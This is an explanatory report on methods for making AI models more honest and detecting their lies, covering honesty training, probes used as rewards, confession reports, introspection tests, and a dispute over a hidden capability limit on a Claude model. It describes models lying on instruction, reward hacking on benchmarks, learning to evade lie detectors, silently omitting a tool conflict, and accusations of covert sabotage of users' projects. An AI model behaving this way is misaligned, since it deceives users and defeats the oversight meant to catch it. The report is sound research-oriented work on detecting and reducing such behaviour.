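*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* summarizes a late 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers compared techniques for improving honesty and detecting lies in five settings where models make statements they believe to be false. Simple methods worked best. Training on general honesty data raised honesty from 27 to 65 percent, and asking the model to classify its own statements detected lies with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88.

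Casademunt and colleagues trained their censored Qwen models on similar data in two formats. In one, the system prompt encourages deception and the model learns to answer honestly anyway. In the other, the model has already deceived the user and learns to admit it. Both formats cover situations where a model might otherwise lie. Training on questions it already answers honestly would teach it little.

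Results on models that researchers have trained to lie can look better than they are. Basani, Tan and Li (2026) studied models trained to obey hidden instructions in the user's prompt, and found that training them to report honestly on themselves often erased the hidden behaviour. That may satisfy a developer who only wants the behaviour gone, but it doesn't show that the model has become more honest about what it does.

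The censored models are a better test because their false answers came from ordinary commercial training. Casademunt and colleagues got the most reliable improvement on these models from honesty training and two kinds of prompt. One prompt contained 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions. The other replaced the chat format with a document that criticised a censored AI's reply and stopped just before an "Unbiased AI" answered. The researchers also tried steering the models towards honesty, tuning the layer and strength on separate questions, but this was less reliable. No method removed all the false answers.

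The developer can keep the same probe after adding a prompt, but should check that it still works with the new wording. The old probe may no longer work after honesty training.

### Retraining by AI researchers

Retraining takes a lot of expert time, because someone has to think of a method, run it and check for damage. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave this work to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team of five agents worked on one of ten failures, including deception in Gemma-2-2B and sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers.

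The score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covers:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 40 to 70 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve results on one test scored zero overall.

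Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by six experienced human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results, which the humans could not, and because their figure comes from the best of about 150 attempts. Sycophancy was much harder, and the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap in two runs with all their tools.

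The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's scores on exam questions, mathematics or following instructions. But they tested instruction following with only 200 prompts, so the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed, but all ten lowered the instruction-following score, by 9.5 to 12 points for deception and four other failures. No single drop was statistically clear. But if rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. Although some of the results shared a model and so weren't fully independent, honesty training probably makes these small models somewhat worse at following instructions.

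Running five agents for 48 hours cost only about $960, at about $4 an hour each, plus the GPUs. The method also worked on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on its best set, about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the gap in simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The researchers did not test whether such improvements last through extensive further training.

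Steering was useful here for making training data. Almost all of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and Anthropic says that the agents used steering to produce cleaner examples. If a steered model tells a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, a developer can save that reply and train the unsteered model to produce it. The developer can also discard any replies that steering garbles before training, whereas users of a steered product would see them. Using steering to make training data therefore avoids some of the risks of steering the finished model, but it brings the side effects of retraining.

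### Using the internal signal as a reward

Honesty training, like honesty steering, is unlikely to help with the Volvo question, because nobody is pressing the model to say "BMW". A developer could instead use the internal signal to train the model.

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding true statements takes a lot of labor or compute if a person or another model has to check each one. A probe can score them with almost no extra compute.

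Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes this way to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Another Google model, which could search the web, labeled claims in Gemma's answers as true or false, and they trained probes on those labels. One probe finds specific claims in an answer, and a second classifies each claim as true or false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction. Two more probes grade these, and their scores are the reward.

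Goodfire, the company behind the research, says training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. If the model with web search had been the judge, that money would have covered only three to five steps.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent with no loss on standard benchmarks. Only about 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from the effect of corrections on later text, since a model that has just corrected an error is less likely to build on it. The remaining 12.5 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves. A developer who switched off the probes after training would keep only a small part of the benefit. Without retraining, the model with probes and inline corrections still reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent, more than half the full effect. Retractions count as successes, so these figures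 don't measure how many more right answers users would get.

The main worry is that a model optimised against a detector may learn to satisfy the detector instead of becoming more truthful. Goodfire replies that the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't earn a higher reward by changing its own hidden states. After training, the probes worked as well on the new model as on the original, and the researchers could still use them to choose the best of 32 corrections.

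That is encouraging evidence from one model. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. Training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from existing answers instead of its own fresh attempts, and a strong penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. Goodfire's model learned from its own fresh attempts, so other safeguards, such as the frozen copy, probably explain more of its result.

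A reward can also be useless without any evasion. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robot control, found that choosing actions that scored much higher on internal features did not make the robot more successful. When models are trained on factual claims, the danger is greatest with popular misconceptions, because a probe may reward the model for repeating them. Developers should therefore check a sample of the trained model's claims against outside sources.

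### Acting on disagreement without changing the answer

A developer can leave the model's answer alone and use the signal to decide what happens next. The system can show the answer with a warning, decline to answer, have the model reason for longer, or send the question to a person.

This choice matters in the logic test, where the probe disagreed with the 4B model on about 82 of the 1,200 conclusions. The probe was right on 52 of those and missed another 30 of the model's errors.

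| What the system does with the 82 disputed answers | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model's answer | 1,118 | 82 | 0 |
| Uses the probe's answer | 1,140 | 60 | 0 |
| Declines to answer | 1,088 | 30 | 82 |
| Asks a person who is always right | 1,170 | 30 | 0 |

A person would have to check only 7 percent of the questions to remove almost two thirds of the errors. Developers could also limit longer reasoning to that 7 percent, though it would not fix every case.

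The choice between overriding and declining depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Let q be the share of disputes in which the signal is right. Count a right answer as worth 1, a wrong answer as costing c, and no answer as worth 0. Overriding then has an average value of q − (1 − q)c, so it is better than declining only if

c < q/(1 − q)

Here q is 52/82, which gives a limit of about 1.7. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, the system should decline to answer.

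A mistaken warning also does less damage than a mistaken correction, because it leaves the right answer in place. This matters because detectors often fail on unfamiliar material. EleutherAI, a research group, found that each of the five linear probes it tested gave reversed readings on at least one new dataset. Research published by Anthropic found that trained lie detectors barely outperformed prompted models in some cases, and that larger prompted models often did better. The best signal for a warning may therefore come from asking another model. Developers would still have to measure how often the warnings are wrong, because too many false ones would teach users to ignore them.

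### Reading without overriding

Some faults call for a change outside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. The researchers used simple code examples to find an internal direction for reward hacking. They then checked the direction's meaning by looking for the web text that activated it most strongly, which included a passage about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and not in normal use.

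Three leading open models reward hacked in 50 to 96 percent of attempts at common agent benchmarks. The probes caught hacks that other language models missed when reading the written reasoning. Goodfire suggests pausing a run when the probe detects a hack, and using the flags to find impossible tasks and faulty tests, which developers can then fix before further training. At such rates, nobody could review every flag, but repairing one faulty test could prevent many hacks. The researchers are still studying how well these measures work.

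Other internal readings can show that a correct answer leaves out something important. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, which puts hidden states into words, suggested that the model had calculated 491 before using the code tool and registered the discrepancy as it answered. A second method confirmed the early calculation. The answer needed no internal correction towards truth, since 491 is right, but a warning could have told the user that the tool had returned a different number.

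These descriptions are better suited to investigations than to live warnings. They often contain invented details, so the researchers rely mainly on themes that recur across several tokens. They also take a lot of compute, since describing the hidden state at a single token can require generating several hundred tokens. But they can help researchers find the cause of a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

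### Asking the model to report on itself

A developer can also get a warning from the model itself. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models could identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any uncertainties. Training rewards the report separately, and only for honesty, so a model that cheats keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets more for reporting it.

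*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard programming task to explain why this should encourage honesty. Suppose a genuine solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance. Training will favour the trick. A false report about the trick might have a 50 percent chance of convincing its judge, but an honest report is easier to support because the model can show how the trick worked. If the judge accepts honest reports more than half the time, honesty earns the higher reward.

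OpenAI tested this by training with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to cheat on writing tasks with strict sentence lengths, for instance by putting "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. The judge got worse at catching these failures in the answers, but the model eventually reported nearly all of them in its confessions, which were trained with the same weak judge.

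In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have left 22 percent of its violations unreported.

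Almost all the unreported failures involved genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Confessions are therefore better at exposing cheating than factual errors like "BMW", for which a probe may be more useful. They also take extra computation and don't correct the answer. Barak and colleagues add that a confession may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, though the model's written reasoning might reveal them.

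### When internal correction still has an advantage

Internal correction is in principle most useful when the right answer can be read inside the model but the model can't produce it any other way, as may be true in the Volvo case. But KAPPA's large improvements came on multiple-choice questions and mostly disappeared in free text. Developers should try longer reasoning first, since it can also recover facts that repeated sampling misses.

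Speed can also favour internal correction. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no time, while reasoning may take thousands of tokens and a person may take hours. A product that must reply immediately could use a correction that has passed its tests, at least where wrong answers do little harm. On a yes-or-no question, though, the system can replace the answer without changing the hidden states.

A developer may also be unable to retrain the model, or may need a temporary fix while retraining is under way. An internal correction suits both cases.

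Finally, an internal correction can counteract a harmful prompt. If a business customer writes a system prompt with an instruction to lie, adding a request for honesty gives the model two conflicting instructions. Steering doesn't depend on which one the model follows, and it made Llama-3.3-70B much more honest while an instruction to lie remained in place. The most effective steering method also badly damaged ordinary replies, so a developer would want to switch it on only after detecting such a prompt.

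## What should users be told?

When a developer corrects an answer internally, the text doesn't show it. Someone who reads "Volvo Buses" can't tell whether the model would have given that answer by itself. A public dispute over what developers owe such users began in June 2026, although the steering in that case was meant to make answers worse.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes one paragraph of it about requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing chips for them. When Fable 5 received such a request, Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains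 only a small number of weights. The wording ("methods such as") doesn't specify how much Anthropic would rely on steering.

For risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly handed over to a weaker model. Here it would keep answering, and users would see no sign that its answers had been weakened. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Those organisations could still be heavily affected. If they sent 1 percent of all traffic, about 3 percent of their requests would have received weakened answers.

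The case is evidence about secrecy, since Anthropic gave separate reasons for the limit and for hiding it. It does not show that internal correction is wrong, because a truth correction has the opposite aim to the limit.

Anthropic imposed the limit because Fable 5 might help other companies build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break them. It kept the limit secret for practical reasons. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which means fewer false positives and an earlier release.

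Some critics objected to the limit itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. His objection would apply equally to an open refusal. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.

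Anthropic soon stopped hiding the limit. Fortune (2026) dates the reversal to June 10, and the revised system card is dated June 11. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the limit. In the revised card, Anthropic (2026) explains that flagged requests in its apps now go to the latest Claude Opus model, and users see a notice naming that model. When a flagged request comes from a developer's own software, the system blocks it by default and returns the general category of the reason.

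Anthropic warned that this openness might mean users saw more false positives, so some people with harmless requests would now get the weaker model. But they would know they were getting it, and could rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

### The accusations in November

Five months later, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the accusations to a November 24 post. One developer, Astropulse, compared an image model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had trained for 4,000. According to *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (虎嗅网, 2026), a sharply critical Chinese commentary, Astropulse found Gemini's model better and said that Claude had frozen part of the other model against explicit instructions. Another user reported that Claude had cut a learning rate, which sets how fast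 a model learns, by a factor of 100.

These accounts are weak evidence of sabotage. Astropulse's two runs used different code, and an ordinary mistake could explain the difference. Gemini also audited Astropulse's other projects and reported "active decisions" to slow down the tools, but code alone can't show why a model wrote it.

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic employee, replied on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and attributed the behaviour to excessive caution. In the same reply, Arbus conceded that Anthropic had used hidden safeguards in Fable 5's first two days. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) reports both the denial and the admission.

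Arbus also described a newer limit. While training Fable 5.2, which was released on November 9, Anthropic held back the model's abilities in researching model architectures and in tuning the low-level programs that run on AI chips. 虎嗅网 reports that this kept those abilities close to the level of Opus 5.5, a model from September. Users know about this limit, but it can't be switched on or off during a conversation because it is in the weights.

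A third explanation, which doesn't involve a limit, is that the model gives up early. Kowalski (2026), in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work*, points to Anthropic's system card, in which the related model Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. A user whose project fails therefore has to work out whether the cause was a bug, a model that gave up early, a limit set in training or a hidden intervention, which Anthropic denies but users can't rule out.

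### Which objections apply to a truth correction

Users can't work around a change they don't know about. That matters less when the change improves most answers, but even a good correction spoils some. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, and a correction fixes 40 percent of its errors but spoils 1 percent of its right answers, accuracy rises by about one point. But of the answers that switch between right and wrong, nearly a third become wrong.

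A correction that helps almost everyone could also harm particular users, such as an engineer who asks only about obscure bus parts, where the probe performs poorly. An engineer who knows about the correction can test it on those questions, switch it off if the developer allows that, or use another model.

Changing an internal correction without telling users makes research harder to reproduce, whether the answers get better or worse. A researcher who measures a model's hallucination rate in March and again in May assumes that the same name means the same system. If the developer adjusted the steering strength in April, the comparison measures that adjustment, and nobody outside the company can tell. Research on the gap between what a model knows and what it says would be affected most, since it would find a smaller gap and might credit the model instead of the correction. Giving the correction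 a version number would solve much of this problem, as long as researchers can still request the old version.

Secret steering damages a developer's later denials just as much when the intentions are good, because the damage comes from the secrecy. Once a developer admits to it, people who dislike an answer will reasonably ask whether someone steered that one too. The suspicion would be worst on political questions, where people already disagree about whose labels count as true. A developer who had announced every correction and kept logs could use those records to respond. Arbus asked the complaining developers for session numbers to check the logs, but outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's reading of them.

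Anthropic's reason for hiding the limit does not carry over to corrections. People have a motive to get past a restriction, and telling them when it triggers helps them do so. Few people want to get past a correction that turns "BMW" into "Volvo Buses". A business customer who has told a model to lie might want to, but the developer could then keep the detection method private and still tell users that a correction exists.

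A hidden truth correction would also be morally different from the June safeguard, which passed off a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best effort. But it would still leave users with a false idea of what the model can do without help. This matters if they download the model or use a version without the correction.

### Why the model can't be relied on to disclose it

Letting users ask the model whether anyone has altered its answer would be enough only if the model detected the alteration and reported it.

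In a concept injection test, researchers add a steering vector for a concept, such as dogs, to a model's hidden states, tell the model that someone may have planted a thought, and ask whether it notices one. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude models sometimes noticed and named the concept, but called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The best model did both about 20 percent of the time, according to 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

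The same report describes a follow-up by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9 percent of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B 31.7 percent, and neither raised a false alarm. But detecting an injection turned out to be separate from identifying the injected concept. The models may have named the right concept only because steering towards a concept makes a model mention it whatever the question.

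How a researcher asks a model about its internal state strongly affects the answer. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected only 0.3 percent of injections under an ordinary prompt, but 39.9 percent after reading accurate information about how introspection in AI might work. Even when the model denied any injection, its middle layers carried clear signs of one, which faded in the final layers. Asking a model whether its answer left out something it knows can therefore produce another answer that leaves out what it knows.

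At those rates, the model's reports would be a poor warning system. Suppose a correction acts on 200 of 10,000 answers and the model reports 39.9 percent of those 200, or about 80. The informative prompt also raised false positives by 0.6 percentage points. If that were the whole false-alarm rate, the model would wrongly report a correction on about 59 of the other 9,800 answers. It would miss about 120 corrections, and more than 40 percent of its reports would be false.

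It is also unclear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a manipulated prompt to the two usual conditions, an untouched prompt and a steered hidden state. A model that monitors its own hidden states should be able to tell steering from a manipulated prompt. Three open models could not do so reliably, which suggests that they detect oddities in general rather than steering in particular. If a user asked such a model whether it was being steered, it might say "yes" because the question contained a strange phrase.

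Training can improve detection. Singh and colleagues cite a version of Qwen 2.5 32B, trained for the task, that detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false positives. They also cite work on Gemma-3-27B in which adding one vector improved detection reports by about 75 percent on new concepts while leaving most of the underlying computation intact. This is encouraging, but it also means a developer can change how readily a model reports steering without changing much else.

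In *LLM Introspection* (2026), the philosopher Derek Shiller repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller finds the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their own companies can examine, and Shiller argues that those companies now have to show that their models are different.

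Steering can also change what a model reports about itself without changing what it does, and vice versa. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models while they answered questionnaires about risk or performed risk-taking tasks, and compared each effect with that of random directions. Directions built from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but did not change behaviour in any. Directions built from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but did not change the questionnaire answers.

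The researchers then combined one direction of each kind. When both pointed towards more risk, or both towards less, reports and behaviour moved together in 91 percent of cases. When the researchers reversed the questionnaire direction, reports and behaviour diverged in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model. A steered model could therefore describe itself as cautious while taking more risks. The study covers only risk-taking, and a truth correction may behave differently. Still, a developer can't assume that changing a model's answers will change its description of itself to match.

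Developers can still inform users, because the notice doesn't have to come from the model. The program that adds the push can record each use and attach a notice to the reply.

### Four levels of disclosure

| Level | What people learn | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | The developer may correct answers internally | When it happens, or how well it works |
| System-card entry | What triggers the correction, how many answers it fixes and spoils, and its side effects | Whether it affected the answer in front of them |
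| Mark on each corrected answer | That the system intervened here, and ideally what the answer was before | How the correction performs overall |
| Access for auditors | Whether an independent tester confirms the developer's figures | The details, which they have to take from the auditor |

Anthropic had described the June safeguard in the system card, with an estimate of how often it would act but no measure of how much weaker the answers would be. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quoted the passage within days. The outcry shows that such an entry achieves little when users can't connect it to their own conversations.

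The system card is a good place to disclose a correction that acts the same way for everyone. The entry should report the side effects measured in the developer's tests and list the models, languages and prompts those tests covered. Developers should also keep old versions of the card online. Anthropic rewrote the paragraph on its hidden safeguard, and the card's changelog records the change, but readers who want the original wording now have to rely on copies other people made.

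Auditors can discover things that users can't, and it would help them most to be able to run the same questions with the correction on and off. Anthropic already has outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, so this wouldn't be a radical step for it. Auditors should also see a sample of the log, including questions where the correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. Their access can be confidential, which addresses the concern that publishing the exact trigger would help people evade it.

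### Should every corrected answer carry a mark?

Marking corrected answers is useful only if the correction acts on only some answers. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the model's activations at every token, so every reply would carry the mark. KAPPA has the same problem because it changes the hidden state even when its two probes agree.

A developer may not be able to tell whether an internal correction changed a reply. On a multiple-choice question, the system can compare the model's preferred option before and after the correction. In free text, it has to generate the whole reply twice, which roughly doubles the computation, and the two replies may differ only because the program samples tokens at random. The developer could label every reply in which the correction was active, but many of those replies would have been the same without it.

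Readers may also take the mark "Corrected" to mean that the answer was checked, but some corrections replace answers that were right. A more honest wording would be "An automatic check changed this answer from 'BMW'". This shows the user both answers, so they can look up the B58 to see which is right.

A broader objection is that developers shape every answer through training, system prompts and filters without marking any of it, so there is no reason to single out steering. This holds if a correction applies the same push to every reply, since the same change could be made in the weights. But if the correction depends on the question or the user, two people can get different treatment from what looks like the same model, and neither can learn from a description of the average model which treatment they received. The same reasoning would apply to a hidden change of prompt.

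There is little evidence on how users view steering. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used steering to correct a model that classifies images. All eight fixed both faults in their tasks, including some who had not identified the fault or the component responsible. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded, and less on whether an explanation sounded plausible. Seven worked mostly by suppressing components. Participants also warned of ripple effects and of fixes that work on one image but not on others.

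These were specialists who operated the controls themselves, and most had never used steering before. Their reactions suggest that showing the answer before and after a correction would build more trust than describing the method, but ordinary chatbot users might react differently. Labarta and colleagues describe a larger study in which 190 participants rated the emotion in steered text. They could perceive the steering, and the text became less coherent when the steering was strong. The study did not measure whether people trusted the text more or less, or made better decisions with it. Before settling on a design, a developer should test whether people who see marks catch more of the spoiled answers.

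Until someone has done that, the sensible default is to mark an answer visibly when a selective correction has changed its substance and the system can show the original. If the system can't show the original, it should still attach a machine-readable flag showing that the correction acted. Anthropic's software for developers already returns a reason when it blocks a request to Fable 5, so a similar field for corrections would be a small addition. A product that answers questions about drug doses should show users the flag, though one that answers pub quiz questions could reasonably hide it.

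### What company rules and European law require

Under Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its models should behave, Claude may decline all or part of a task without always giving its reasons, but it should not hand over a watered-down result while pretending to have done its best. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. If Claude had chosen to do what the June safeguard did, it would have broken both rules. The constitution governs the model's conduct, but in this case the company produced the same result by intervening itself. It would be odd to hold a model to a standard of openness that its developer can bypass with a steering vector.

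A truth correction aims to improve the answer, so the rule about watered-down work doesn't cover it. The broader demand for honesty is more relevant. If a model denies being steered because it can't detect the steering, it isn't lying, but the user is left with a false belief that the developer could have prevented.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency. Another is human agency, which supports telling people enough to decide for themselves whether to rely on an answer. But whatever its values, a model can't report an internal change that it doesn't detect, so the company has to tell users.

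The European Union's AI Act sets transparency rules for companies, but they mostly concern matters other than internal interventions. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI and marks its output as machine-made could meet both requirements without mentioning that a probe had changed the answer.

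Other parts of the Act come closer to requiring disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models must document them for regulators and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. The instructions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must cover accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it. A correction that noticeably changes accuracy arguably belongs in both sets of documents. But these documents are written for regulators and the businesses that use the system, so a job applicant whose assessment changed because of an internal correction would not necessarily see either one.
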